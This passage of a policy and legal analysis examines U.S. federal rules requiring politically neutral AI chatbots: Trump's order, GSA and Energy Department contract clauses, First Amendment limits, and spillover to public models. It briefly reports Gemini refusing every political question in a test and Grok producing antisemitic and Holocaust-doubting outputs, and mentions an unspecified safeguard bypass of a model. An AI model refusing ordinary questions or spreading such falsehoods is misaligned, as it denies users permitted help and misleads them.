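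Under AOSI, the Park Service could insist on a neutral chatbot for its own website, but it could not require the developer to denounce DEI or to retrain the chatbot it sells to everyone else. Trump's order contains neither demand. Rozenshtein thinks a developer's best argument is that it can't afford to maintain separate models for the government and the public, so a condition on the government's model inevitably controls the public one. He answers that developers can post-train the same base model differently for different customers, and that they can comply cheaply through disclosure. The strength of his answer depends on whether companies actually keep the government's version separate.

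The First Amendment also protects government contractors from retaliation for their opinions. The Supreme Court held this by seven votes to two in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), according to the opinion on FindLaw. Keen Umbehr, who hauled trash for Wabaunsee County, Kansas, had criticized its commissioners over landfill fees and alleged breaches of the state's open-meetings law, and they voted two to one to end his contract.

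Umbehr still had to prove that his criticism motivated the commissioners. They could win by showing that they would have dropped him anyway, or that their interests as a contractor outweighed his interest in speaking, and judges had to give those interests considerable deference. The justices also declined to decide whether a company bidding for its first contract has the same protection. If an agency canceled a developer's contract because its chief executive had criticized Trump, *Umbehr* would apply directly. An agency that canceled because the chatbot it had bought kept lecturing its staff would have a good defense. If an agency cited the contract but was really angry about an answer from the developer's public chatbot, the case would depend on evidence of motive.

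Courts can restrain the government in a contracting dispute, as a federal judge did in March 2026 by temporarily blocking Trump's directive that all agencies stop using Anthropic's technology (Reason, 2026). That dispute concerned military uses of Claude, and Trump had been very public about his anger at the company. But if an agency quietly chose another vendor, the rejected company would have far less to sue over.

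Trump's other DEI conditions are a closer comparison. In February 2026 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted an injunction against parts of his orders on DEI among contractors and grant recipients. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026) informed another appeals court of the ruling three days later. JD Supra's *Fourth Circuit’s Narrow Ruling on Anti-DEI Executive Orders* explains that the judges thought a challenge to the orders as written would probably fail, but did not approve of how officials had enforced them. An AI company would likewise probably do better to contest a particular canceled contract than the whole order. But one of the conditions before the Fourth Circuit covered only programs that violate existing law, while no statute defines the "ideological dogma" that the AI order refers to.

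### Senator Markey's objection and the Grok test

On the day Trump signed the order, Democratic Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts wrote to the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. He called the plan "patently unconstitutional" and urged the companies to fight it (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). Many of them had federal contracts worth millions or billions of dollars, and Markey predicted that they would make sure their chatbots produced nothing that would upset the administration.

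"Patently" is too strong, given *Rust* and the allowance for disclosure. Markey's point about money is better, because it doesn't depend on any official demanding a particular answer. His evidence of a double standard was weaker. He quoted a post in which Grok wrote that xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right, but a chatbot's statements about its own training are unreliable.

The administration replied that it was undoing bias, not imposing it. In a summary of the week's announcements, Sacks (2025) argued that beating China in AI would be a "Pyrrhic" victory if American models enforced ideological bias and censorship of their own. He said the order "discourages tech companies from writing DEI into their models", a practice he said the Biden administration had encouraged. On a call with reporters, he promised that contracts would require accuracy and truthfulness.

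Those explanations partly help the order's critics, because Sacks was describing how companies should build their models, not just which models agencies should buy. At the signing, Trump encouraged "all American companies to join us in rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology". Sacks also told reporters that "really DEI is the main one" among the order's targets. Lawyers for a company that lost a contract would quote all three remarks to argue that the government was using its purchases to suppress one viewpoint everywhere. The government's lawyers would have a serious reply under AOSI, which is that the binding text covers only what agencies buy.

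Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, asked whether the order would bar Grok. His question is a good test of whether officials want neutrality or just oppose DEI. Grok's "MechaHitler" posts of early July 2025 came after xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The Pentagon contracted with xAI the following week, according to Government Executive's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025). xAI did not answer when asked how the order would affect Grok.

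On the text alone, Grok's compliance is mixed. Rozenshtein notes that xAI publishes its system prompts, which is one way to satisfy the neutrality principle. False statements about Jewish people or the Holocaust would still violate the truth-seeking principle. But xAI apologized and changed the model, and a vendor that corrects a fault can keep its contract. National-security systems are exempt, and that exemption may cover much of the Pentagon's use of Grok.

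The exemption doesn't cover the civilian agencies that gained access to Grok in September. *Anti-'woke' policy rollout brings uncertainty for US federal AI deployment* (Whitford, 2025) reported that the Grok deal added to contractors' uncertainty about the order. Hickok, whose organization joined others in warning the budget office about Grok, lists its outputs about "white genocide" in South Africa and others that cast doubt on the number of Holocaust deaths. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told senators that there were "pretty harsh" repercussions for selling the government a model that isn't truth-seeking. As of March 2026, Hickok saw no sign of repercussions, and the administration was expanding its use of Grok.

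This is reasonable evidence of uneven enforcement but not proof, because officials may have tested a later version of Grok and found it acceptable without publishing the results. The groups that complained also couldn't use the order to force a review in court, because Trump included the usual clause under which it creates no enforceable rights against the government.

### Neutral by whose measure?

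The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Axios that neutrality is an "impossible, vague standard" that the administration could "weaponize for its own ideological ends". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who worked in the Biden White House, told Government Executive that the ambiguity "pulls all the power to decide what's acceptable into the administration". The Brennan Center's *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) contends that companies would have to conform to the administration's ideology. *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem*, from the free-market R Street Institute, considers a First Amendment conflict unlikely but also warns that the undefined terms leave this and future administrations wide leeway.

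Rozenshtein gives the best reply. He argues that a government can reasonably prefer a model that doesn't volunteer firm opinions on contested issues, which he calls "weak" neutrality. He agrees that no model can be neutral in a strong sense, because every choice of training data and feedback reflects some values, but people can still tell an open-minded colleague from a dogmatic activist. Some of the vagueness is also deliberate and useful to vendors, because Trump ordered the budget office not to be too prescriptive and to leave them room for different approaches.

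Weak neutrality works well when a chatbot adds moral commentary to an answer about bus times. It helps less with a question such as whether racial bias affects police stops, where an official might call a researcher's finding dogma. The administration's views on what counts as ideology were already on record in its AI Action Plan, released the same day as the order. The plan recommended removing references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from the government's voluntary guide to AI risks.

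Neither Trump nor Vought defined a score that counts as neutral, so a vendor that wants to prove its neutrality also has no target to meet. Vought listed bias tests among the extra documents that an agency may request or skip, although the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that he had directed vendors to measure and disclose their models' political bias. If an agency requests the tests, the vendor picks the questions and the scoring method. Suppose one vendor reports balanced answers on 95 percent of 100 easy pairs of questions, and another reports 80 percent on 500 difficult pairs. The agency can't tell from these results which model is more neutral, or whether either should pass.

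Results also depend on what the tester measures. Anthropic's neutrality instructions made Claude Opus 4.7 more consistent in tone but less consistent in helpfulness, so a test that scored only tone would have shown only the improvement. A chatbot that refused every political question would look perfectly balanced on many tests but be useless to a policy office.

Balance can also conflict with accuracy. If the Park Service rewarded its chatbot for arguing equally well that slavery did and did not cause the Civil War, it would be paying for a worse history guide. A sound test would need to separate questions with a well-supported answer from questions of value, and somebody would have to decide which is which. Vought left that decision to the agencies, so the same model could pass at one department and fail at another.

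Hickok's main criticism is that vendors evaluate their own models. She notes that the budget office's general AI purchasing memo of April 2025 calls for independent evaluation, but Vought's memo on neutrality doesn't mention it. Companies have an interest in good results and can tune a model to do well on a familiar test. Independent testing with published questions would reduce that problem and let outsiders check whether officials hold Grok and Claude to the same standard.

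Without a published standard, vendors have to guess what officials will object to. Neil Sahota, a technologist who advises the United Nations, told NPR that the "very nebulous" demands were "freaking tech companies out". OpenAI, however, said publicly the day after the signing that it was waiting for more detailed guidance but believed its work to make ChatGPT objective already met the order's requirements.

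## From guidance to contract clause, 2026

In a December 2025 memo, Russell Vought told agencies to put the Unbiased AI Principles into their contracts but left most of the wording to them. The General Services Administration (GSA), which sets up contracts that the rest of the government can order from, wrote the clause with the widest reach. That clause, 552.239-7001, went through three versions in 2026. The March proposal included a duty of neutrality, named diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a forbidden dogma, and barred models from refusing requests because of a vendor's policies. The version that took effect on October 19 has no explicit duty of neutrality, but GSA kept the right to test models for ideological content and to suspend them.

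Most of the clause deals with data security and ownership, but the comparison below covers only the terms that concern a model's answers. GSA published the first draft as *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares that draft with the June revision, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the final text.

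| Term | March 6 draft | June 17 draft | Final, effective October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on outputs | "Commercial efforts to ensure" that the model follows both principles | "Ensure" that it does | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Ideology | No favoring of dogmas "such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion"; no intentional partisan judgments | No favoring of "ideological dogma"; no intentional partisan judgments, whether through training data, system prompts or other means | Both bans removed |
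| Refusals | None based on a vendor's discretionary policies | Ban removed | No ban reported |
| Government tests | At any time, with undisclosed benchmarks | Same, but GSA must reveal benchmarks it uses against a vendor | Still allowed, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Suspension | "Until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed" | Same | "At any time" |
| Removal costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap set contract by contract | At most 25% of the affected order |

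### The March draft

GSA took most of the neutrality wording in its March draft from Trump's order, including the DEI example that Vought had cut from his memo three months earlier. But GSA left out the order's exception for ideological judgments that the user prompts or can readily see, and wrote only that contractors "must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments". A speechwriter who asked for a one-sided argument would probably still have got one, since the judgment would have been hers. But developers could no longer have protected themselves by disclosing their own judgments, so Neil Chilson's description of the order as "pretty light touch" didn't fit GSA's draft.

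The March draft's ban on refusals was new. There is a reasonable case for such a ban, because fraud investigators and weapons inspectors do lawful work that a consumer chatbot might refuse to help with, and agencies don't want a vendor's change of policy to interrupt it. But the ban would also have covered political questions. Some developers have their chatbots decline such questions to stay out of political arguments, as Gemini did with every question in the Brookings test. Under the draft, a contractor's model would have had to give a neutral answer instead.

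GSA added that it was not requiring anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. The ban therefore applied mainly to system prompts and filters, and a vendor could apparently have kept any refusal that the model had learned in post-training. An official who saw a refusal would have had trouble telling whether it came from training or from a prompt or filter. The ban was also in some tension with the draft's requirement that contractors report any change that weakened a model's safety guardrails, because many guardrails are policies about what to refuse.

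The tests would have given officials a great deal of discretion. GSA reserved the right to run its own automated benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chose. Contractors would have had to supply the tools for running the tests, but GSA would not have had to show them the questions, method or results. Contractors would also have had to carry out, on request and "to the maximum extent possible", any AI directives from the White House budget office issued during the contract, which could have let officials change what neutrality required after the sale.

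In *GSA's New AI Clause*, the law firm Baker Botts criticizes the draft for offering no standard that separates ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. It warns that an agency might treat companies' testing of their models for demographic bias, which state laws increasingly require, as prohibited ideology.

### The June revision and the comments

Contractors objected at once. GSA extended the comment period and then rewrote the clause. It published the new draft on June 17 in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and took comments until August 3.

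GSA dropped the refusal ban and the reference to DEI. But Pullin and colleagues point out that GSA also made the neutrality duty stricter by removing the words "commercial efforts". A contractor could no longer excuse a biased answer by pointing to its supplier's normal commercial practices. The list of ways to introduce ideology covered nearly everything that shapes an answer: training data, fine-tuning, system prompts and the reference material that a model retrieves.

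Vendors gained some protection in return. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), an agency now had to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating a contract for cause, and contractors could keep trade secrets out of their documentation. But another law firm, PilieroMazza, described the obligations on contractors still covered by the clause as "far more detailed and enforceable."

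GSA received more than 75 comments, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). In *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), filed on behalf of small and medium-sized technology companies, ACT worried mainly about the secret tests. It argued that a contractor could work hard on neutrality and still lose its contract because an agency read the principles differently. The contractor would learn how the agency had measured neutrality only after termination had begun, and the draft set no minimum time for fixing the fault. ACT added that the tests might change with a new administration, or because an official disliked how a company had negotiated, and cited the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a sign that this could happen.

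As ACT acknowledged, the government has a good reason to keep the exact benchmark questions secret, since companies would otherwise build models to pass the test. ACT proposed that agencies give contractors a general description of the benchmarks at the start and then stick to it. That is a sensible compromise, because contractors would know what the test covers without seeing the questions.

ACT's objection to the wording about training data is less convincing. It argued that virtually every model would violate a ban on embedding ideology through "training data selection", since all developers select their data intentionally. But the draft prohibited intentionally embedding a partisan judgment, and a developer can choose data deliberately without doing that. ACT made a stronger argument about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A small company that builds on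 one can't audit the developer's choices, so it can't show that nobody slanted the model on purpose.

Many larger contractors have the same difficulty. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) explains that most contractors integrate or use a model that somebody else developed, so they cannot "guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold the platform provider responsible for everything those models do, and urged GSA to withdraw the clause. Nvidia, by contrast, objected that GSA was placing duties on publishers of open models who might never receive government data. Will reports that Microsoft was also concerned about the treatment of open and third-party models.

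These complaints matter for what chatbots say, because a contractor who is liable for a model it can't retrain can still add its own instructions to the developer's, or pick the model officials seem least likely to object to. Either would make the product more cautious, even if no one had shown that the original model was biased.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, made the most direct case against the neutrality duty. *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) argues that "nonpartisan" and "neutral" are too unclear to translate into technical measures, and that no developer can guarantee accuracy in a probabilistic system. BSA also saw a contradiction in requiring contractors to reduce bias while discouraging them from filtering outputs. It asked for a duty of "commercially reasonable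 efforts" and for widely available tests instead of the government's own. It warned that even with these changes, contractors who don't know what the principles mean won't be able to configure a model to follow them.

The companies and their trade groups argued mostly about cost, liability and property. In a filing summarized in PSC (2026), the Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower license and stronger protection for intellectual property, and asked for a phased timetable and lighter burdens. Three Republican senators, Roger Wicker, Todd Young and Ted Budd, also complained about contractors' liability for their AI suppliers in a June letter to GSA, according to BSA. Civil-liberties groups were more concerned with the principles themselves. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information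 Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy and Technology named them as a key concern in a joint letter.

The difference doesn't prove that the companies were comfortable with the politics of the clause. A company that hopes to sell to the government has good reason to call a rule unworkable rather than call it censorship.

### What changed in October, and what survived

GSA released the final version of the clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a way of changing its contract terms before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it immediately and could choose to add it to existing contracts. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, says the clause covers chatbots, agents and document tools in which a language model is a material feature, but not AI that a contractor uses only internally. The clause overrides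 conflicting terms of service. GSA planned to add it on November 6 to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large catalog of ready-made contracts.

GSA deleted the list of principles and the ban on partisan judgments, and a spokesperson credited "stakeholder feedback" for the revisions in general. The remaining duty on outputs closely resembles the order's truth-seeking principle, and almost any buyer could ask for the same. The contractor need only make reasonable efforts to meet this duty, but it extends to how the contractor will "design, train, and configure" the model.

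The cap on removal costs is also a real concession. After termination for cause on a $1 million order, a contractor could owe at most $250,000. On OpenAI's $1 contract the maximum would be 25 cents, so the cap would remove almost all of the risk for the nearly free deals of 2025.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" when the principles mostly disappeared. She thought the changes showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". But she noted that GSA had limited options, because Trump's order still tells agencies to buy only models that follow the principles.

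Some requirements from the March draft remain. Contractors must still provide, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", even though the clause no longer lists those principles. A vendor has to consult the order or the memo to find out what to test for, and the order names DEI. Contractors must also report within seven days any material change that materially increases a model's output bias.

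The tests for "unsolicited ideological content" also remained. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected that the phrase was vague and "could mean very different things to different people". She worried that officials could label content ideological as a reason not to work with a company. She did not object to testing for bias, which she considers a significant problem in some models.

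The final clause broadened GSA's power to suspend a model. The drafts allowed suspension until a vendor had fixed its "performance issues", which implied that such issues had to exist and that the suspension would end once they were fixed. Under the final clause, GSA "retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time". This adds less than it seems to, because federal contracts commonly let the government end a purchase for its own convenience. Unlike an ordinary customer, however, GSA can also run ideological tests on the model before suspending it.

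When asked for a statue's date, the park chatbot from the discussion of Vought's memo gave it and, on the software company's instruction, added that many people find the statue hurtful. Suppose the Park Service had bought the chatbot through GSA. Under the March draft, an official could have treated the instruction as an ideological judgment that the company had intentionally encoded, even if the company had shown it to the Park Service beforehand. In June the company would have had even less room to argue, since GSA listed system prompts by name. Under the final clause, the company has a good argument that it broke no rule, because the date is right and the remark is probably accurate. But a government test could still flag the remark as unsolicited ideological content, and the Park Service could switch the chatbot off the same day.

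So the final clause makes it much harder to impose a formal penalty for ideology but leaves plenty of room for informal pressure. An official could still hint at suspension to get rid of a remark that no contract term forbids, which is jawboning. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, similarly expected the pared-back version to have "significantly fewer harmful effects" and saw less opportunity in it for "political weaponization", but thought an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor" by interpreting accuracy and objectivity broadly.

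He is probably right that the final text is better than either draft. A vendor accused of failing to make reasonable efforts can defend itself with test results, sources and records of its work. Proving that a model was free of dogma would have been much harder.

### The Energy Department's clause

The Energy Department wrote its own neutrality clause before GSA finished. The department told contracting officers in an acquisition letter of May 8, 2026, to add the clause to new contracts in which AI is a predominant part of the purchase, and to existing ones where practicable. The letter exempts national-security systems. It also leaves out, for now, the management and operating contracts under which outside organizations run most of the department's national laboratories, because of the "complexities" of applying the policy to research.

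Energy's definition of neutrality is more even-handed than GSA's March wording. A model must not "systematically favor or disfavor" any party, ideology or viewpoint in its default behavior. The clause names no dogma and makes an exception for users who explicitly request a perspective. The words "systematically" and "default" also help vendors, since a single slanted answer would not be a violation.

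"Any viewpoint" is too broad if an official reads it literally. The belief that greenhouse gases don't warm the planet is a viewpoint, and an accurate model will always disfavor it. The clause also requires factual, grounded answers, which should settle that case, but it doesn't state which requirement takes precedence when the two conflict.

Energy leaves most of the testing to contractors. They must run periodic evaluations for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and provide summaries on request. The clause is unclear about who chooses the prompts, referring to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites". Baker Botts feared that an agency might treat demographic work of this kind as ideology under GSA's March draft. A vendor selling to both agencies could have had to produce a bias report for Energy while worrying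 about how GSA would interpret it.

If the department finds a material violation, it may send the contractor a written notice with a deadline for correction. The contractor must then fix the problem at its own expense. If it fails, officials can withhold payment, suspend particular functions, terminate the contract or record the failure in the company's past-performance evaluation, which other agencies may consult before hiring it. This process gives vendors more warning before a suspension than GSA's final clause guarantees. But the Energy Department can also demand the system prompts and safety policies that materially affect a model's behavior, and it requires advance notice of content moderation changes likely to affect neutrality.

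GSA's retreat therefore did not end neutrality requirements in other agencies' contracts. Trump's order still requires agencies to include such terms, and they can follow Energy's example. The same developer may now have one federal contract that explicitly requires political neutrality and another that requires only accuracy.

### The enforcement record

Neither Will's reports nor the trade groups' filings mention a vendor that an agency has tested, suspended or refused for ideological content. The government did try to cut off Anthropic, but over limits on military uses of Claude. The companies base their fear of arbitrary termination for a political answer on the clause's wording and that dispute.

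It is too early to conclude that agencies won't use these powers. GSA's clause became mandatory only on October 19, and Energy's had been in force for less than six months by then. Enforcement could also be hard to see from outside. None of the reported changes to GSA's clause would require an agency to publish its test results, and an official who prefers another vendor's model can often buy that one instead. A company might also edit its system prompt before it bids, leaving the agency nothing to enforce.

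Agencies may hold better evidence. Vought told them to give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles, and the Energy Department requires contractors to have a process for handling complaints about biased or inaccurate outputs. If agencies released those complaints and the vendors' replies, outsiders could see which answers federal employees objected to and whether anyone changed the model as a result.

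## Do changes made for the government reach all users?

A developer that sells to federal agencies can meet a neutrality requirement by setting up a separate version for the government or by changing the model that all its customers use. If it changes the shared model, the purchasing rule also affects people who have nothing to do with the government. This spillover also matters legally, because the Supreme Court lets the government specify what it buys but does not let it control a contractor's speech outside the contract.

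No public evidence shows that a developer changed its public chatbot's political answers to satisfy a federal contract. But several developers have adjusted their public models in the name of neutrality. In June 2026, a government order aimed at some of Anthropic's users led the company to cut off access to two models for all its users.

### Which layers a developer can separate

Developers can most easily limit a change to government users when they make it outside the model itself, in the system prompt, filters or web sources. A developer can use one system prompt for agencies and another for consumers. Anthropic already does something similar by adding its neutrality prompt on the Claude website but not for software that calls the model directly. An agency could also restrict its chatbot to official websites without affecting anyone else's searches.

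A separate version for the government can still reach the public, because agencies put chatbots on their websites. If the company behind the invented park chatbot deletes its line about the harm that monuments cause, answers will change for park visitors but not for other customers of the underlying model.

Separate post-training takes more work, though an experiment in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* suggests the extra work can be small. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on roughly 500 prompts to make its tone more balanced and another 500 to make it equally helpful to both sides. For tone, an AI judge compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample and gave the highest reward to answers midway between them. For helpfulness, it rewarded direct answers and penalized refusals and heavy hedging. Consistency of tone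 rose from 21 to 62 percent, and consistency of helpfulness rose from 52 to 95 percent.

The researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. A developer could in principle load those extra weights for agencies and leave them out for everyone else. But it would have to repeat the work and the testing for each new model, and the leading models are much larger than Qwen3-14B.

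As in the earlier experiment with economics questions, the training also changed the model's responses on other subjects. Before training, the model's choices between outcomes placed a lower value on the lives of every non-white racial group tested than on white lives. Afterwards, the values were much closer to equal. This side effect was welcome, but others might not be, and a developer that retrained its shared model for a federal buyer would expose all its users to that risk.

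If a developer adds or removes training text to please the government, the change will reach all users. Limiting it to a separate government version would require a second full training run, and no agency pays enough to justify one.

### Where the legal duty falls

Trump's order requires agencies to buy "only those LLMs developed in accordance with" the Unbiased AI Principles (Federal Register). "Developed" covers work done long before a sale, most of which goes into the shared model. On a strict reading, a developer could not comply by putting a neutral government prompt on top of a slanted model. But under the order, contracts must also require "the procured LLM" to comply, and vendors can satisfy part of the neutrality principle by disclosing a system prompt. A developer can therefore reasonably argue that only the version it sells to the government has to be neutral.

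The General Services Administration's March 2026 draft clause left unclear whether changes made for the government would reach all users. It required that a system be "developed and monitored" under the principles, which could affect every version, but GSA would have tested the system "as deployed and configured for government users". A vendor could have passed that test by using a separate prompt for government users. The ban on refusals required no retraining either, so a vendor could have applied it to the government version alone.

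The draft's ownership terms would have made some kinds of spillover a breach of contract. A vendor that tuned a model for the government would have had to reserve it for the government's exclusive use unless a contracting officer agreed otherwise in writing. The vendor also could not have used officials' prompts, or the answers they received, to improve its products for other customers. For example, if an official complained about an answer and attached the conversation, the vendor could have corrected the government's version but could not have used that conversation to retrain the public one.

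GSA wrote those terms to protect government data and property, not to protect the public from political influence. They did not cover work that a vendor did independently, without the government's confidential information. A developer that wanted to maintain only one model could therefore change it before bidding and sell it to everyone, and no contract would show that the government had caused the change.

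The final clause, which Will quotes, covers how a contractor will "design, train, and configure" a model. The words "design" and "train" apply to the shared model more clearly than the March draft's testing language did. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the contractor must also pass the clause on to subcontractors that design or develop a model handling government data.

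This wording makes spillover more likely but less worrying, because GSA removed the explicit duty of neutrality. If a developer makes its shared model more accurate for the Park Service, other users benefit. The danger is that officials decide what counts as inaccurate, and that GSA keeps the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content".

### When a separate version is worth paying for

Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year from the public, and a separate government version would cost it $10 million a year to train, test and run. Changing the shared model would cost nothing extra, but might drive some customers away. Changing the shared model is cheaper only if the company loses less than $10 million a year in public revenue, which is 0.05% of the total, or about 42,000 subscribers paying $20 a month.

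The result depends heavily on the size of the company and on the kind of change:

| Yearly cost of a separate version | Public revenue | A uniform change is cheaper if it loses less than |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $20 billion | 0.0005% |
| $10 million | $20 billion | 0.05% |
| $100 million | $20 billion | 0.5% |
| $10 million | $1 billion | 1% |
| $10 million | $200 million | 5% |

A large developer has so much revenue from the public at stake that a separate government version may be worthwhile even if it is expensive. A small developer has more reason to make the change for all users. If a system prompt is enough, though, the separate version might cost only $100,000, which a developer of either size could easily afford.

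Whether a change reaches all users also depends on how broad it is. Few people would cancel a subscription because a chatbot stopped ranking presidents, so even the largest company might save money by making that change for everyone. Adding a lecture to every political answer could drive away far more than 42,000 subscribers. The changes most likely to spread are therefore narrow ones that users are unlikely to notice.

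The developer can also decline the contract. If the government pays it $5 million a year, a separate version that costs $10 million loses money. On these figures, the developer does best to decline unless making the change for all users would cost it less than 0.025% of its public revenue.

The calculation leaves out several effects that could matter more than these numbers. A uniform change might attract customers who thought the old chatbot was biased. A company that kept two versions might suffer if someone published their different answers to the same question. Employees might resign over either choice, and foreign governments might not want a model adjusted for the US government.

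The most important omission is the fear of other penalties. Suppose the developer believes that its public chatbot's answers add one percentage point to the risk of a $2 billion loss from an investigation or a blocked product. That added risk has an expected cost of $20 million, twice the price of the separate version. A separate version wouldn't reduce the risk, because an angry official could still read the public chatbot's answers. The developer would have to change the public chatbot. Officials' threats can therefore lead a developer to change its product for all users even when the contract gives it no reason to.

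### Government editions and their prices

The four main American chatbot companies have all sold government editions, mostly to meet security and purchasing requirements. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025 so agencies could run the chatbot in their own Microsoft cloud. Anthropic built Claude Gov for national-security agencies and said in June 2025 that the model refuses less often when handling classified material. Google sells Gemini for Government, and xAI sells Grok for Government.

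Claude Gov shows that a developer can give officials a model that behaves differently from the public one. But the difference Anthropic described concerns classified work. None of the four companies has published a comparison of how its government and public editions answer political questions, so those answers may be identical.

The first deals cost the government almost nothing. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025), and Anthropic offered its business and government versions of Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025). By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI products through OneGov, the program behind these deals, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026).

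The revenue from these contracts gave the government very little leverage in 2025, because no company would retrain a model used by hundreds of millions of people to protect so little money. The companies evidently wanted something else, such as later sales, a large group of habitual users or good relations with the administration. An official could threaten all of these by canceling a contract.

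Some of the later sales have now happened. GSA (2026) announced a 27-month agreement, expected to begin on October 1, under which agencies pay half price for their use of OpenAI's models, with no minimum. The discount applies "across ChatGPT models", which suggests that agencies mostly use the same models as other customers, some of them in cloud systems that meet federal security rules. By late November, GSA's *Buy SI* price list (SI is "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term) showed a 40 percent discount on Claude. Gemini for Government still cost 47 cents per agency, and Grok for Government 42 cents.

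Charging by use could make the contracts much more valuable. If a million officials each used $10 of ChatGPT a month at the normal price, OpenAI would collect $60 million a year at the discounted rate, six times the $10 million cost of the government version. OpenAI would also have much more to lose if an agency suspended its model.

Agencies may also find it harder to carry out such a threat. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who welcomed GSA's final clause, argues that staff come to depend on a tool while it is cheap, and that the government's position then weakens because switching would be disruptive. She writes in a research paper quoted by FedScoop that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal." She was writing about prices and contract terms, but an agency whose staff rely on ChatGPT every day would also hesitate to switch it off over an answer about a statue.

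### Approvals that cover the public model

The government has much more leverage when it can stop a company from releasing a model. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

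This is the best-documented case of a government restriction on some users reaching everyone, although it affected access rather than political answers. Anthropic apparently couldn't separate its customers by nationality that evening, so it applied the restriction to all of them. A developer that gets an urgent demand about a chatbot's answers might do the same if it has no separate version ready.

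The stated reason was security. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but objected that the method had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Bove (2026) reported on July 1, in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, that Anthropic had restored Fable worldwide after the administration relaxed the controls.

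On June 26, OpenAI voluntarily limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI had surely noticed what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. It cites an Axios report that the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch on July 8.

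The administration disputes this description. Trump's June 2 order on AI security disclaimed any licensing requirement, and a White House official denied approving companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. But two people familiar with the matter said in the same report that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models.

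Even a short delay in releasing a model could cost a developer more than a federal contract brings in. If a new model accounts for a tenth of the hypothetical developer's $20 billion in annual revenue, a two-week delay costs about $77 million. Making a separate government version would not prevent this loss, because the government is deciding whether the public model can go on sale.

Officials could abuse this power to influence answers. The Center for American Progress finds it "easy to imagine" the administration secretly demanding unconstitutional changes to content as a condition of release. The International Center for Law & Economics, a more market-minded group, views the June order more favorably in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), but it also warns that voluntary reviews could give future administrations too much leverage over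 developers.

Neither group offers an example of such a demand, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Security reviews of models that can find ways into computer systems have an obvious nonpolitical purpose. But Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that, as of October 2026, the administration had not published its framework for reviewing models. Outsiders therefore can't check that it concerns only security.

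### Neutrality work on public models

Three companies announced in 2025 that they had measured or reduced political bias in models used by the public. Each announcement fits the administration's demands, but none of the companies gave the order as its reason.

Meta made its changes before the order, when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. It wrote that the leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics, and attributed this to the kinds of text available online. It reported that Llama 4 refused to answer fewer than 2 percent of questions on such topics, compared with 7 percent for Llama 3.3, and showed a strong political lean about half as often. Meta lets anyone download Llama, so these changes reached every developer who built on the new model.

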